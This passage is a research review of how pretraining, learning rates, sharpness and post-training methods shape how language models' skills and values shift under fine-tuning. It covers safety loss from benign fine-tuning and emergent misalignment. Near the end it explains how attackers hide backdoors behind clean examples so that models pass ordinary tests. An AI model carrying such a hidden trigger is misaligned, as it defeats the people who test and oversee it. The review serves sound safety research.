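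Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. The longer-trained models forgot more because the same movement did more damage.

A lower learning rate can compensate for longer pretraining if the model can still learn the new task at that rate, but on some tasks it couldn't. Even with the best rate for each model, longer pretraining eventually worsened web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks. On two classification tasks, it also worsened performance on the task itself.

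Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds 2dγ²s to the loss, where d is the network's width and γ² is the noise variance. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 through noise, while learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers it by 0.04 and adds 0.1. Late in pretraining, only weak features remain, so learning each new one increases the loss under noise overall.

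Sharpness explains only part of this fragility. The Hessian predicted the rise in loss well for small changes to the weights, but for changes as large as those from real fine-tuning, the loss rose substantially more than predicted.

### The same training loss by different routes

A higher learning rate usually makes a model learn more in a given number of steps, which alone might cause more forgetting. Rofin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing runs at equal training loss. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of constant learning rates, until the models overfitted or reached 30,000 steps. At several points in each run, they tested general ability with six multiple-choice benchmarks of science, common sense and language.

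All four models lost some ability. Among runs with the same training loss, those with higher learning rates lost more ability.

The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had rotated each model's internal representations. They recorded activations at one layer of the original and fine-tuned models, found the main directions along which each model's activations varied, and averaged the angles between the two sets of directions. The average is 0 if fine-tuning left the directions unchanged. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. In Gemma 3, a separate measure based on interpretable features agreed almost perfectly with this one.

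To find out why, Rofin and colleagues looked at how the loss and the rotation of the representations change along a single update. Rotation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the step, but each further increase in step size lowers the loss by less. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 10 units and rotates the representations by 1, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by 16 and rotates them by 2. Lowering the loss by 160 then takes 16 small steps, with a total rotation of 16, or 10 large steps, with a total rotation of 20.

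Later pretraining checkpoints behaved just like earlier ones trained at a higher learning rate, which suggests that the later checkpoints were sharper. Measuring sharpness directly requires the Hessian, which is impractical to compute for a large model, so the researchers estimated sharpness by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. On a 14-million-parameter model, this estimate closely followed the true value.

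The estimates suggest that the sharpness comes from the learning-rate schedule. At a constant learning rate η, sharpness in many neural networks rises to about 2/η and then stays near it. Lowering the rate raises this ceiling, from 10,000 at a rate of 0.0002 to 100,000 at 0.00002. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B kept a constant rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3 for 500 steps, forgetting and rotation both jumped at the same point in pretraining.

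However, the researchers tried to show causation and failed. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps from a late checkpoint, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to different pretraining data disturbed it, and they acknowledge that they cannot claim causality.

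### Changing the pretraining recipe

Watts and colleagues provide some of the missing causal evidence because they varied the pretraining itself. In more than 80 runs, they pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens. A higher peak learning rate reduced later forgetting, even when it made the base model slightly worse. Shortening the learning rate decay also reduced forgetting. Decaying it over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but the shortest decay they tried, 5%, gave the least forgetting for a given amount of learning.

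They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly. After 60-million-parameter models were fine-tuned to the same loss on code, pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 in the model pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 in the one pretrained with ordinary AdamW. In a larger test, the researchers took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. After mathematics training, it forgot 31% less than a copy trained on those 50 billion tokens with the usual recipe.

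These results help explain why Springer and colleagues' small models became more fragile with longer pretraining, even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. Their longer runs also had longer decays. Longer pretraining alone does not necessarily make a model more fragile. On several datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile with more pretraining, but the SAM models did not within the range tested.

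Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, also affects how a model responds to fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Two base models of the same size, trained on the same text, can therefore respond differently to fine-tuning because of optimiser settings unrelated to their values.

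### A pull back or a fragile model

According to the theory of elasticity, more pretraining makes a model tend to return to its original distribution. The overtraining research suggests instead that more pretraining, at least with the usual learning-rate decay, makes a model easier to disturb. Whether these accounts conflict depends on the outcome:

| Outcome of the same fine-tuning after longer pretraining | Elasticity predicts | Sharpness predicts |
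|---|---|---|
| Loss of old abilities | Less | More |
| Learning of a new behaviour | Slower | Faster at low learning rates, erratic at high ones |
| Loss of the new behaviour in later training | Faster | Faster |

Both can hold for persistence, since either would produce the faster rebound that Ji and colleagues found after longer pretraining.

The evidence on old abilities favours sharpness. The elasticity theorem implies that fine-tuning on a small dataset changes the loss on the pretraining corpus less when that corpus is larger. Springer and colleagues measured perplexity on text of this kind and found that it changed more in models pretrained on more data, which is a further reason not to apply the theorem to ordinary fine-tuning.

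The longest-trained OLMo-1B checkpoint followed instructions less well after fine-tuning. This could mean that it resisted the new behaviour, but it could equally mean that the updates damaged abilities the behaviour depends on. Fine-tuning at a very low learning rate would help to distinguish these explanations because it should do little damage. If the longer-trained model still learned more slowly, that would support elasticity.

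Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after the learning-rate decay would be a better test. Both have been trained on similar numbers of tokens, so elasticity predicts that they should be about equally malleable, while sharpness predicts that the later one should change more. SmolLM3's sudden rise in forgetting during the decay fits the sharpness account. Developers often change the pretraining data mix at this stage too, so the test would have to keep the mix constant.

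These studies of pretraining length and sharpness all measured capabilities, not values. A model's politics and its ability to answer science questions could change independently. The erosion of Llama 3.2 1B's pro-welfare preference in Brazilek and Dunn's study resembles the damage expected in a fragile model, but fragility remains a speculative explanation without sharpness measurements for both that model and Mistral 7B.

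### Learning rate and harmful behaviour

In its review of earlier work, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) observes that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate affects the loss of safety. An early exception is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), whose researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. Before this training, a GPT-4 judge rated 0.3% of the model's answers as highly harmful. After one pass through the data, the share depended heavily on the settings:

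| Examples per update | Learning rate 0.00002 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmful share at every batch size. A twofold gap between two models fine-tuned at the same rate is therefore weak evidence of any difference beyond their best learning rates. Smaller batches, which mean more updates per pass, also tended to do more harm. More passes did not tend to increase harm. With full fine-tuning, the harmful share was 16.1% after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. However, another study cited in the 2025 review found that harm increased with more passes.

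More recent work also found that lower learning rates did less damage to safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on subsets of the harmless Dolly data at several learning rates. At a rate of 0.00001, harmful requests succeeded only 13.9% of the time, even after training on the subset the paper ranked as riskiest.

How safe a low learning rate is depends on the model. *DataRx* (2026) compares versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. Mistral, which started with the weakest safety training, still lost much of its safety at a rate of 0.00002, which the paper treats as conservative. Higher rates usually gave better results on the tasks, so developers have a reason to use them.

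In a study of emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, a fall of 76.5%, while the model retained 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. This looks like Rofin and colleagues' result, in which reaching the same goal more slowly causes less collateral change. But a model can score close to the maximum on the task while its training loss is still falling, so the slower run may simply have trained the model less.

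Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using training loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, varying the learning rate (0.00001 or 0.00003), its warm-up and the shape of its schedule. They then looked for pairs of runs where one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Such a pair would mean that one run had taught the model the bad advice at least as well as the other, with less spread to other subjects.

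The largest advantage from a schedule was 16 or 17 points out of 100 with only 24 test questions, but only 1.5 to 4 points with at least 200. Lower training loss generally went with worse alignment, and on 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.75 to 0.84. In this experiment, misalignment depended mainly on how well the model had learned the bad advice, and the schedule made little difference.

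That appears to conflict with Rofin and colleagues, who found large differences at equal training loss. But Zhang and colleagues' two learning rates differ only by a factor of three, and a LoRA adapter may limit how far the representations rotate. Forgetting a skill and acquiring a bad disposition may also respond differently to the learning rate. Neither study measured both outcomes in the same runs, which would be the most useful next step.

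The number of training steps matters as much as the learning rate, and its effect depends on the data. Schreiber and Goldstein's models trained on insecure code had learned 93% of the task, on average, by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. With reckless medical advice, the last safe checkpoint came within the first four of 40 steps. Early stopping is somewhat less safe than these figures suggest, because the researchers defined the last safe checkpoint as the latest one without a statistically significant difference, and a small effect can easily miss significance.

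Stopping early can also hide a shift. With a system prompt designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. The effect was much weaker in DeepSeek-V3.1. When prompted to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

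Some of the difference between models also comes from how they respond to training of any kind. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher alignment scores at the start, which had further to fall, lost more after training on insecure code (correlation −0.60). But the starting score did not predict how much worse models scored after insecure code than after secure code (−0.15), so the pattern is weak evidence about susceptibility to harmful content in particular.

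### Adapters and full fine-tuning

The training method can matter more than the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and with full fine-tuning. Both runs used the same data, prompt format, batch size and 750 updates. On questions unrelated to code, 3.4% of the LoRA model's answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

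Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter fits insecure code most easily by making the model broadly bad, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure code as a narrow habit. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made about a fifth of the model's answers misaligned, so this advantage is not general.

LoRA also used a lower learning rate (0.00001) than full fine-tuning (0.00002). Since LoRA usually needs the higher rate, its run was probably the gentler of the two, and an overly strong adapter is unlikely to explain its higher misalignment. Still, Drake and Eberstadt describe rank and learning rate as a dose, and doses are hard to compare across the two methods without a sweep of each.

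Other comparisons of rank change several settings at once. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the rank-1 and rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct differ in learning rate, the parts of the model they cover, and α, which scales the adapter's output. If the output is multiplied by α divided by the rank, as is usual, the multiplier is 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapter.

Settings vary just as much between studies. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes the same rank and scaling as Drake and Eberstadt's, but a learning rate ten times higher. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the recipe changes with model size:

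| Study | Rank | α | Learning rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | 32 | 64 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | 32 | 64 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 7 to 20 billion parameters | 32 | 32 to 64 | 0.00001 | 2 |
| *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 70 billion parameters | 32 | 32 to 64 | between 0.000005 and 0.00005 | 7 |

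The 70-billion-parameter model was trained for longer to ensure that it converged, which is sensible for producing misaligned models to study. But the extra training means that a difference between this model and the smaller ones cannot be attributed to size.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two models needs to test each at a range of learning rates, from rates at which it learns almost nothing to rates at which it becomes incoherent. A single shared rate could be near the bottom of one model's useful range and near the top of the other's. Using the rate that works best for each model on the training task is better, but it still tests each model at only one rate.

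The comparison should then use points where the models have learned the training data equally well. Training loss can identify these points across runs of one model. It can mislead between models, because their tokenisers split text differently and one model may have predicted the data better before fine-tuning. Measuring loss per character corrects for the difference in tokenisers. Testing the trained behaviour on new questions from the same subject helps account for the difference in starting points, although scores on that test can reach their ceiling while training is still changing the model in other ways. It's safest to use both measures.

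Watts and colleagues' way of comparing base models could be adapted to study value shifts. They fine-tune each model with many settings, plot what it learned against what it forgot, and compare the best trade-offs each model can reach. The adapted version would plot the shift in values on unrelated questions against learning on the trained subject, with a second plot for general capability. Saving checkpoints during each run would add points with little extra compute and show whether the ranking of models depends on when training stops.

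Both models should also have the same data in the same order, batch size, test questions, judge and prompt format. The format can matter. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs on insecure code, the misalignment rate was 4.8% with a plain-text format and 2.1% with the model's own chat format. Adapters should have the same scaling and reach equivalent parts of each model, which may not have been true for Qwen3.8-27B in EMERGE. At least one full fine-tuning run per model would show whether the adapter causes a gap between the models.

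Each run also needs a benign control with the same learning rate and number of steps. With five learning rates, three random seeds and two datasets, that comes to 30 runs per model.

Estimating sharpness takes little extra compute because it requires adding noise to the weights but no training. The noise has to be scaled to the size of each model's weights. If the sharper model shifts more at a shared learning rate, but the gap closes when both models have learned the data equally well, a pretraining prior isn't needed to explain the difference. If the two models' curves cross, neither is more resistant overall, and which one resists more depends on how hard they are fine-tuned.

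## The mix of fine-tuning data and the order of training methods

A released model's post-training may also affect how it responds to fine-tuning, but developers rarely publish the details. Some researchers have therefore post-trained base models themselves, so they know which opinions each model was trained on, in what proportions and in what order.

### Instruction data sets a model's opinions early

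Bhatia and colleagues used four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained all the weights of each model on one of two popular instruction datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca of synthetic instructions with answers from another OpenAI model. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views.

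In all four models, stances moved early in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and in the direction of the dataset. WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. In line with these shifts, Bhatia and colleagues found that 72.3% of the WildChat examples closest to their test topics were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Most of WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5 declining to take a side. Of 500 neutral examples they checked, 62% were refusals of some kind.

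Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, comparing DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for diverging from its starting point. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model, and its training signal fades once the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

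None of the three methods changed stances much on most topics, probably because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in length, tone or style but take nearly the same position. But on UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is not negligible compared with the shifts from SFT. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and others, which reports that the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models comes mainly from SFT.

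To find out whether the data or the methods were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset with a clear conflict of values. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. These are the results on immigration for the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat:

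| Method | Rise in support when supporting answers were chosen | Rise in opposition when opposing answers were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Preference training can change a model's values when the responses in each pair express different values. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the methods to their loss functions, but they also trained DPO at a learning rate of 0.00001, twenty times the rate they used for PPO and SimPO. Without a run at matched rates, it is unclear how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its loss function and how much from the higher learning rate.

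They also describe DPO as only partly able to overturn a stance set by SFT. This holds for immigration, but on abortion, training on opposing answers raised the probability of opposition by 0.90, making it the dominant stance.

PPO was not always weak either. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO on the opposing answers raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. The paper prints identical shifts for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, evidently by mistake, so it is unclear which model the figure describes. PPO trains a model on answers it writes itself. A model that has learned from WildChat to avoid taking sides may write too few opinionated answers for PPO to reward. If so, its resistance to PPO came from its instruction data.

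### The same preference data on Llama and Qwen

The DPO runs also allow a comparison of two base models with the same data, the same learning rate and the same SFT beforehand. Averaged over the 11 topics, the WildChat-trained models shifted as follows:

| Chosen answers | Measure | Llama 3 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Rise in support | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Opposing | Rise in opposition | 0.49 | 0.23 |

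Qwen moved as far as Llama towards support but less than half as far towards opposition, and its opposition rose less than Llama's on every topic. On climate action, both models lost about 0.4 of their support when trained on opposing answers. Llama shifted to opposition, which rose by 0.57, while Qwen mostly became neutral and its opposition rose by only 0.08.

If the learning rate had been too low for Qwen, it should have lagged in both directions. The asymmetry suggests that Qwen resisted particular content, which fits a prior better than it fits a general difference in sharpness. This evidence is not conclusive, because Bhatia and colleagues report one run per condition and both models may have been near the ceiling for support on some topics, which would hide a difference in that direction. The prior could also come from how each model responded to WildChat and not from pretraining.

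### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

Real fine-tuning data seldom supports only one side. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of data supporting each side. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which the majorities of two groups chose answers on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. The researchers used half of the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings, and the other half to test whether the opinions spread.

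For each pair of groups, they built eleven versions of the training data, in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They then trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the main experiment, only the last stage used the mixture under test, and the earlier stages used balanced data. The mixture determines how often the first group's answer is the target in SFT, the chosen answer in DPO, or the rewarded answer in GRPO.

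If a model gives the first group's majority answer to n₁ questions and the second group's to n₂, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally. If p is the first group's share of the training data, the amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data did:

amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

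Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic. After training, the model gives the Democratic answer to 88 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 10 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score excludes those 2, so it is 88/98, or about 0.90, and its amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A model that matched its data exactly would have an amplification of zero but would still favour Democrats.

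On questions covered by the training data, the models usually leaned further than their data. The table gives this amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of groups and all unbalanced mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible value is 25.

| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
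| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Average | 12.9 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

The training path mattered more than the model. Averages for the paths range from 4.4 to 16.5, and averages for the models only from 9.5 to 12.9. The three models were within two points of each other after SFT alone, but differed much more after SFT and GRPO, where Qwen hardly amplified the imbalance. With balanced data, GRPO left OLMo with almost complete confidence in its answers and Qwen with no clear preference, and the paper does not explain why.

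The order of the last two stages also mattered. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model's answers so consistent that all eight of GRPO's samples often give the same option, which leaves little training signal for a later GRPO stage. DPO does not depend on sampling, so it still has a strong effect when it comes last.

On questions outside the training data, agreement shifted in the same direction but by less, and it levelled off once one group's share passed about 70%. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, in both training and testing, came close to matching the proportions in their data. Reasoning reduced the exaggeration, but the models still learned their preferences from the mixture.

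### What the amplification scores measure

Part of the amplification comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues record only the model's most probable answer, so a model that has learned to give the Democratic answer a 70% probability is scored as if it always chose that answer. When they rescored the models using the full probability distribution, amplification fell on every path, most of all for SFT, but remained positive on average.

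The paths also used different learning rates, with SFT at 0.0002, forty times the rate for DPO and GRPO. Lower rates are normal for preference training, so the results are a fair guide to ordinary post-training. But they don't separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate, since a low rate in the last stage would leave any model closer to where it started.

A more serious problem is that the models often seem to have memorised which option number went with a question, more than they learned opinions. In training, they answered every question with the number of an option. When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the effect of the training data mostly reversed, so models trained on more Democratic answers now gave more Republican ones. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially on the training paths that continued past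 SFT. Released assistants are sensitive to option order as well. Three of them changed their answers to about half of the questions, on average, between the reversed version and the other formats.

For this reason, the preferences in this study are best seen as trained responses in a familiar format. Bhatia and colleagues avoid this problem by judging free text, and they also find that SFT quickly moves models towards the opinions in the data. However, they don't check the finer comparisons between paths.

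Other parts of the result are better supported. On the party questions, amplification appeared with three random seeds in all three models. It was somewhat stronger with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, but Liu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

### Removing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested how hard it is to undo a learned preference by using SFT to make eleven versions of each model, from fully Republican to fully Democratic. They then put each version through the five paths again, with all eleven mixtures in the last stage.

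A second round of SFT on near-balanced data removed every preference, however strong it had been. In all three models and from all eleven starting points, agreement reached 0.5 when the new data was somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic.

DPO kept more of the old preference. Balanced data left Llama-3.1-8B close to its original position. A fully Republican version became neutral only when 70% of the chosen answers were Democratic, and a fully Democratic version became neutral only when 60% to 70% were Republican.

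In the most extreme case, the fully Republican Llama remained Republican even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers. Its agreement score had started at 0.00, so it probably wrote almost no Democratic answers for GRPO to reward. The fully Democratic version started at 0.98 and still gave an occasional Republican answer, and GRPO could move it to neutral but no further.

The three models differed most when the path included both DPO and GRPO. This is the number of starting points, out of eleven, from which no mixture restored neutrality:

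| Path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

OLMo is the most resistant of the three models when GRPO comes last and the least resistant when DPO comes last, so testing only one order would give a misleading ranking.

These longer paths were also harder to reverse because every stage before the last used the original mixture, so a model on a three-stage path had learned its old preference twice before the researchers tried to remove it. The extra round of training may account for some of the resistance that Liu and colleagues attribute to combining DPO with GRPO. SFT may also erase preferences so well partly because its much higher learning rate produces larger steps.

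### The same answers with different histories

Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues tested this on 297 versions of each base model, trained on the party questions. They compared each version's preference after its first stage of training with its preference at the end, then tried to push that version towards the party its answers favoured less.

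They pushed the model in five ways. Two used the prompt, with one telling the model that other people or researchers favoured the opposing answer and the other telling it to ignore its instructions and give that answer. A third altered the model's activations while it was answering. The last two changed the weights, one by halving the update from the last training stage and the other by fine-tuning on 40 examples of the opposing party's answers. The flip rate is the share of answers matching the model's preferred party that switch to the other party's answer.

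The results for the instruction to ignore earlier instructions and for the 40 examples show the pattern:

| Preference after the first stage | Instruction: Llama | Instruction: Qwen | Instruction: OLMo | 40 examples: Llama | 40 examples: Qwen | 40 examples: OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and later kept | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Clear, but later changed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
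| Neutral | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The three models differ by at most 0.11 within each row and type of test. Training history matters much more. Fine-tuning on 40 examples flipped about a quarter of the answers when both stages had taught the same preference, and more than half when a later stage had changed it.

This is direct evidence that resistance can come from a model's training history. The versions of Llama-3.1-8B in this experiment all have the same pretraining, size and architecture, yet some are twice as malleable as others under the same fine-tuning. If a company had released two of them as finished assistants, outsiders might well have attributed the difference to something more fundamental about the model.

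A model's resistance also depends on the method used to shift its preference. Fine-tuning easily shifted models whose preference had already changed, but prompts hardly affected them. Prompts had the most effect on models that began neutral. Those models had been trained on contradictory answers to the same questions, which may have taught them to rely more on other parts of the text, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. The pattern for prompts and for changes to the weights held in all three models, but the results for altered activations varied.

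The tests pushed a model whose preference had been reversed back towards its original preference, so its high flip rate is a form of rebound. Huang, Chen and Dong found a similar effect in Gemma 2 2B, which relearned its original behaviour faster the longer it had been trained in that behaviour. Here, though, the model returned to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and not to its pretraining, so the size of the pretraining corpus cannot explain the rebound.

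How well the reversal held also depended on the training method. After DPO had turned a fully Republican Llama into a Democratic one, halving the DPO update returned 94% of the Democratic answers to Republican. When a second round of SFT had made the change, halving that update returned 38%. So DPO can produce a model that agrees with the new data but whose old preference is easy to restore. Liu and colleagues report this breakdown by method for Llama only.

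Released assistants have training histories of this kind. When Liu and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of their three models, the results after SFT differed from those for the base models by an average of only 0.02 in agreement. The results after DPO and GRPO differed more, especially with mostly Republican data, even though every path began with SFT on the survey questions. A round of SFT that seems to erase earlier preferences may therefore still leave traces that later training brings out.

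### Diluting opinions with ordinary data

Developers often mix a small specialised dataset with a larger amount of general material. In the experiments so far, the general material has not diluted the values in the specialised data in proportion to its share of the mix.

Liu and colleagues kept their 2,500 party examples and added between 2,500 and 12,500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Amplification after SFT fell slightly in all three base models, but adding more than 2,500 questions did not consistently reduce it further. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they tested on all five paths, adding an equal amount of general data did not change which paths amplified the imbalance.

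This is probably because general questions do not contradict the opinions. Training on a chemistry question does not push the model to change its answer about gun laws, and the model still sees each of the 2,500 opinion examples three times. Data that gives the other party's answers to the same questions also reduces the share of the original opinions, but it contradicts them too, which is why a near-balanced second round of SFT worked so well.

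Dilution has a larger effect when the opinions have to spread to other subjects. In Graham and colleagues' economics experiment, it clearly weakened the shifts on other topics, but they tested the mixture only on GPT-4.1, which is not an open-weight model.

Ordinary data can also carry values if a model wrote it. Liu and colleagues had versions of Llama-3.1-8B with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions each from tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics, and trained three smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' agreement scores on the covered survey questions differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the model, in the same direction as their teachers' scores. That is small compared with the teachers' gap of 63 points, but the training data contained no survey questions, and the effect appeared in all three model families.

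### Overfitting and backdoors

Mixing in unrelated text has the clearer benefit of stopping a model from overfitting to the subject of the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. Even on unrelated web text, the difference indicated the subject of the training data. For example, training a model on false claims about baking shifted its activations slightly towards baking, whatever the input. When every training document concerns one subject, this constant bias lowers the training loss.

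The researchers then added ordinary web text to 40,000 synthetic documents about false facts and trained three small models on the mix (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B). Adding one page of web text for every ten documents substantially reduced the traces. With two pages per document, steering the models with the activation difference no longer produced text much closer to the training documents than the models' normal output.

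Adding web text weakened the false beliefs more in some models than in others. Llama 3.2 1B needed the least web text to lose its traces, but it also absorbed the false facts noticeably less well. The beliefs weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma. Llama would therefore look more malleable when trained on the undiluted documents than on the mixture, and a comparison of the three models could depend on how much web text the researchers included. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to.

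Clean data can also help hide bad behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Attackers usually train one by pairing bad examples that contain the trigger with clean examples that do not, which teach the model to behave normally without it.

Such clean examples lower the share of bad data without making the model safer, so that share is a poor measure of risk. Backdoors also make it harder to establish that a model has resisted a dataset, because a model with a backdoor can behave well on every ordinary test prompt. A researcher who measures only its average shift would record it as unchanged.

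## Putting values in during or just after pretraining

Researchers who post-train base models themselves control everything the models learn after pretraining, but not the pretraining itself. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base differ in pretraining text, tokeniser, architecture and learning-rate schedule. If one resists a fine-tune, any of these differences could be the reason. To show that a pretraining prior causes resistance, researchers must pretrain models that differ only in the text meant to create the prior, then give them identical fine-tuning.

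Few researchers have put values in during pretraining because it is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training one 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch at about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000. Most others add documents to a finished base model, which costs far less but leaves the original pretraining unchanged.

### Assistant data in base models

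Base models already refuse some harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, while their chat versions refused 90%.

To find the mechanism, the researchers computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised refusal rates to more than 88%. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost stopped them from refusing. Directions taken from the chat versions worked in these two base models too, so post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

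One likely source of a base model's prior is text written by other assistants. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2, the generation after the Qwen model in this test, partly on text generated by earlier Qwen models and on instruction data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both released after ChatGPT, whose answers had by then spread across the web. The prior may therefore come from the post-training of earlier models. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 4B was slow to adopt opposing stances, and assistant text in its pretraining could explain this as easily as human writing could.

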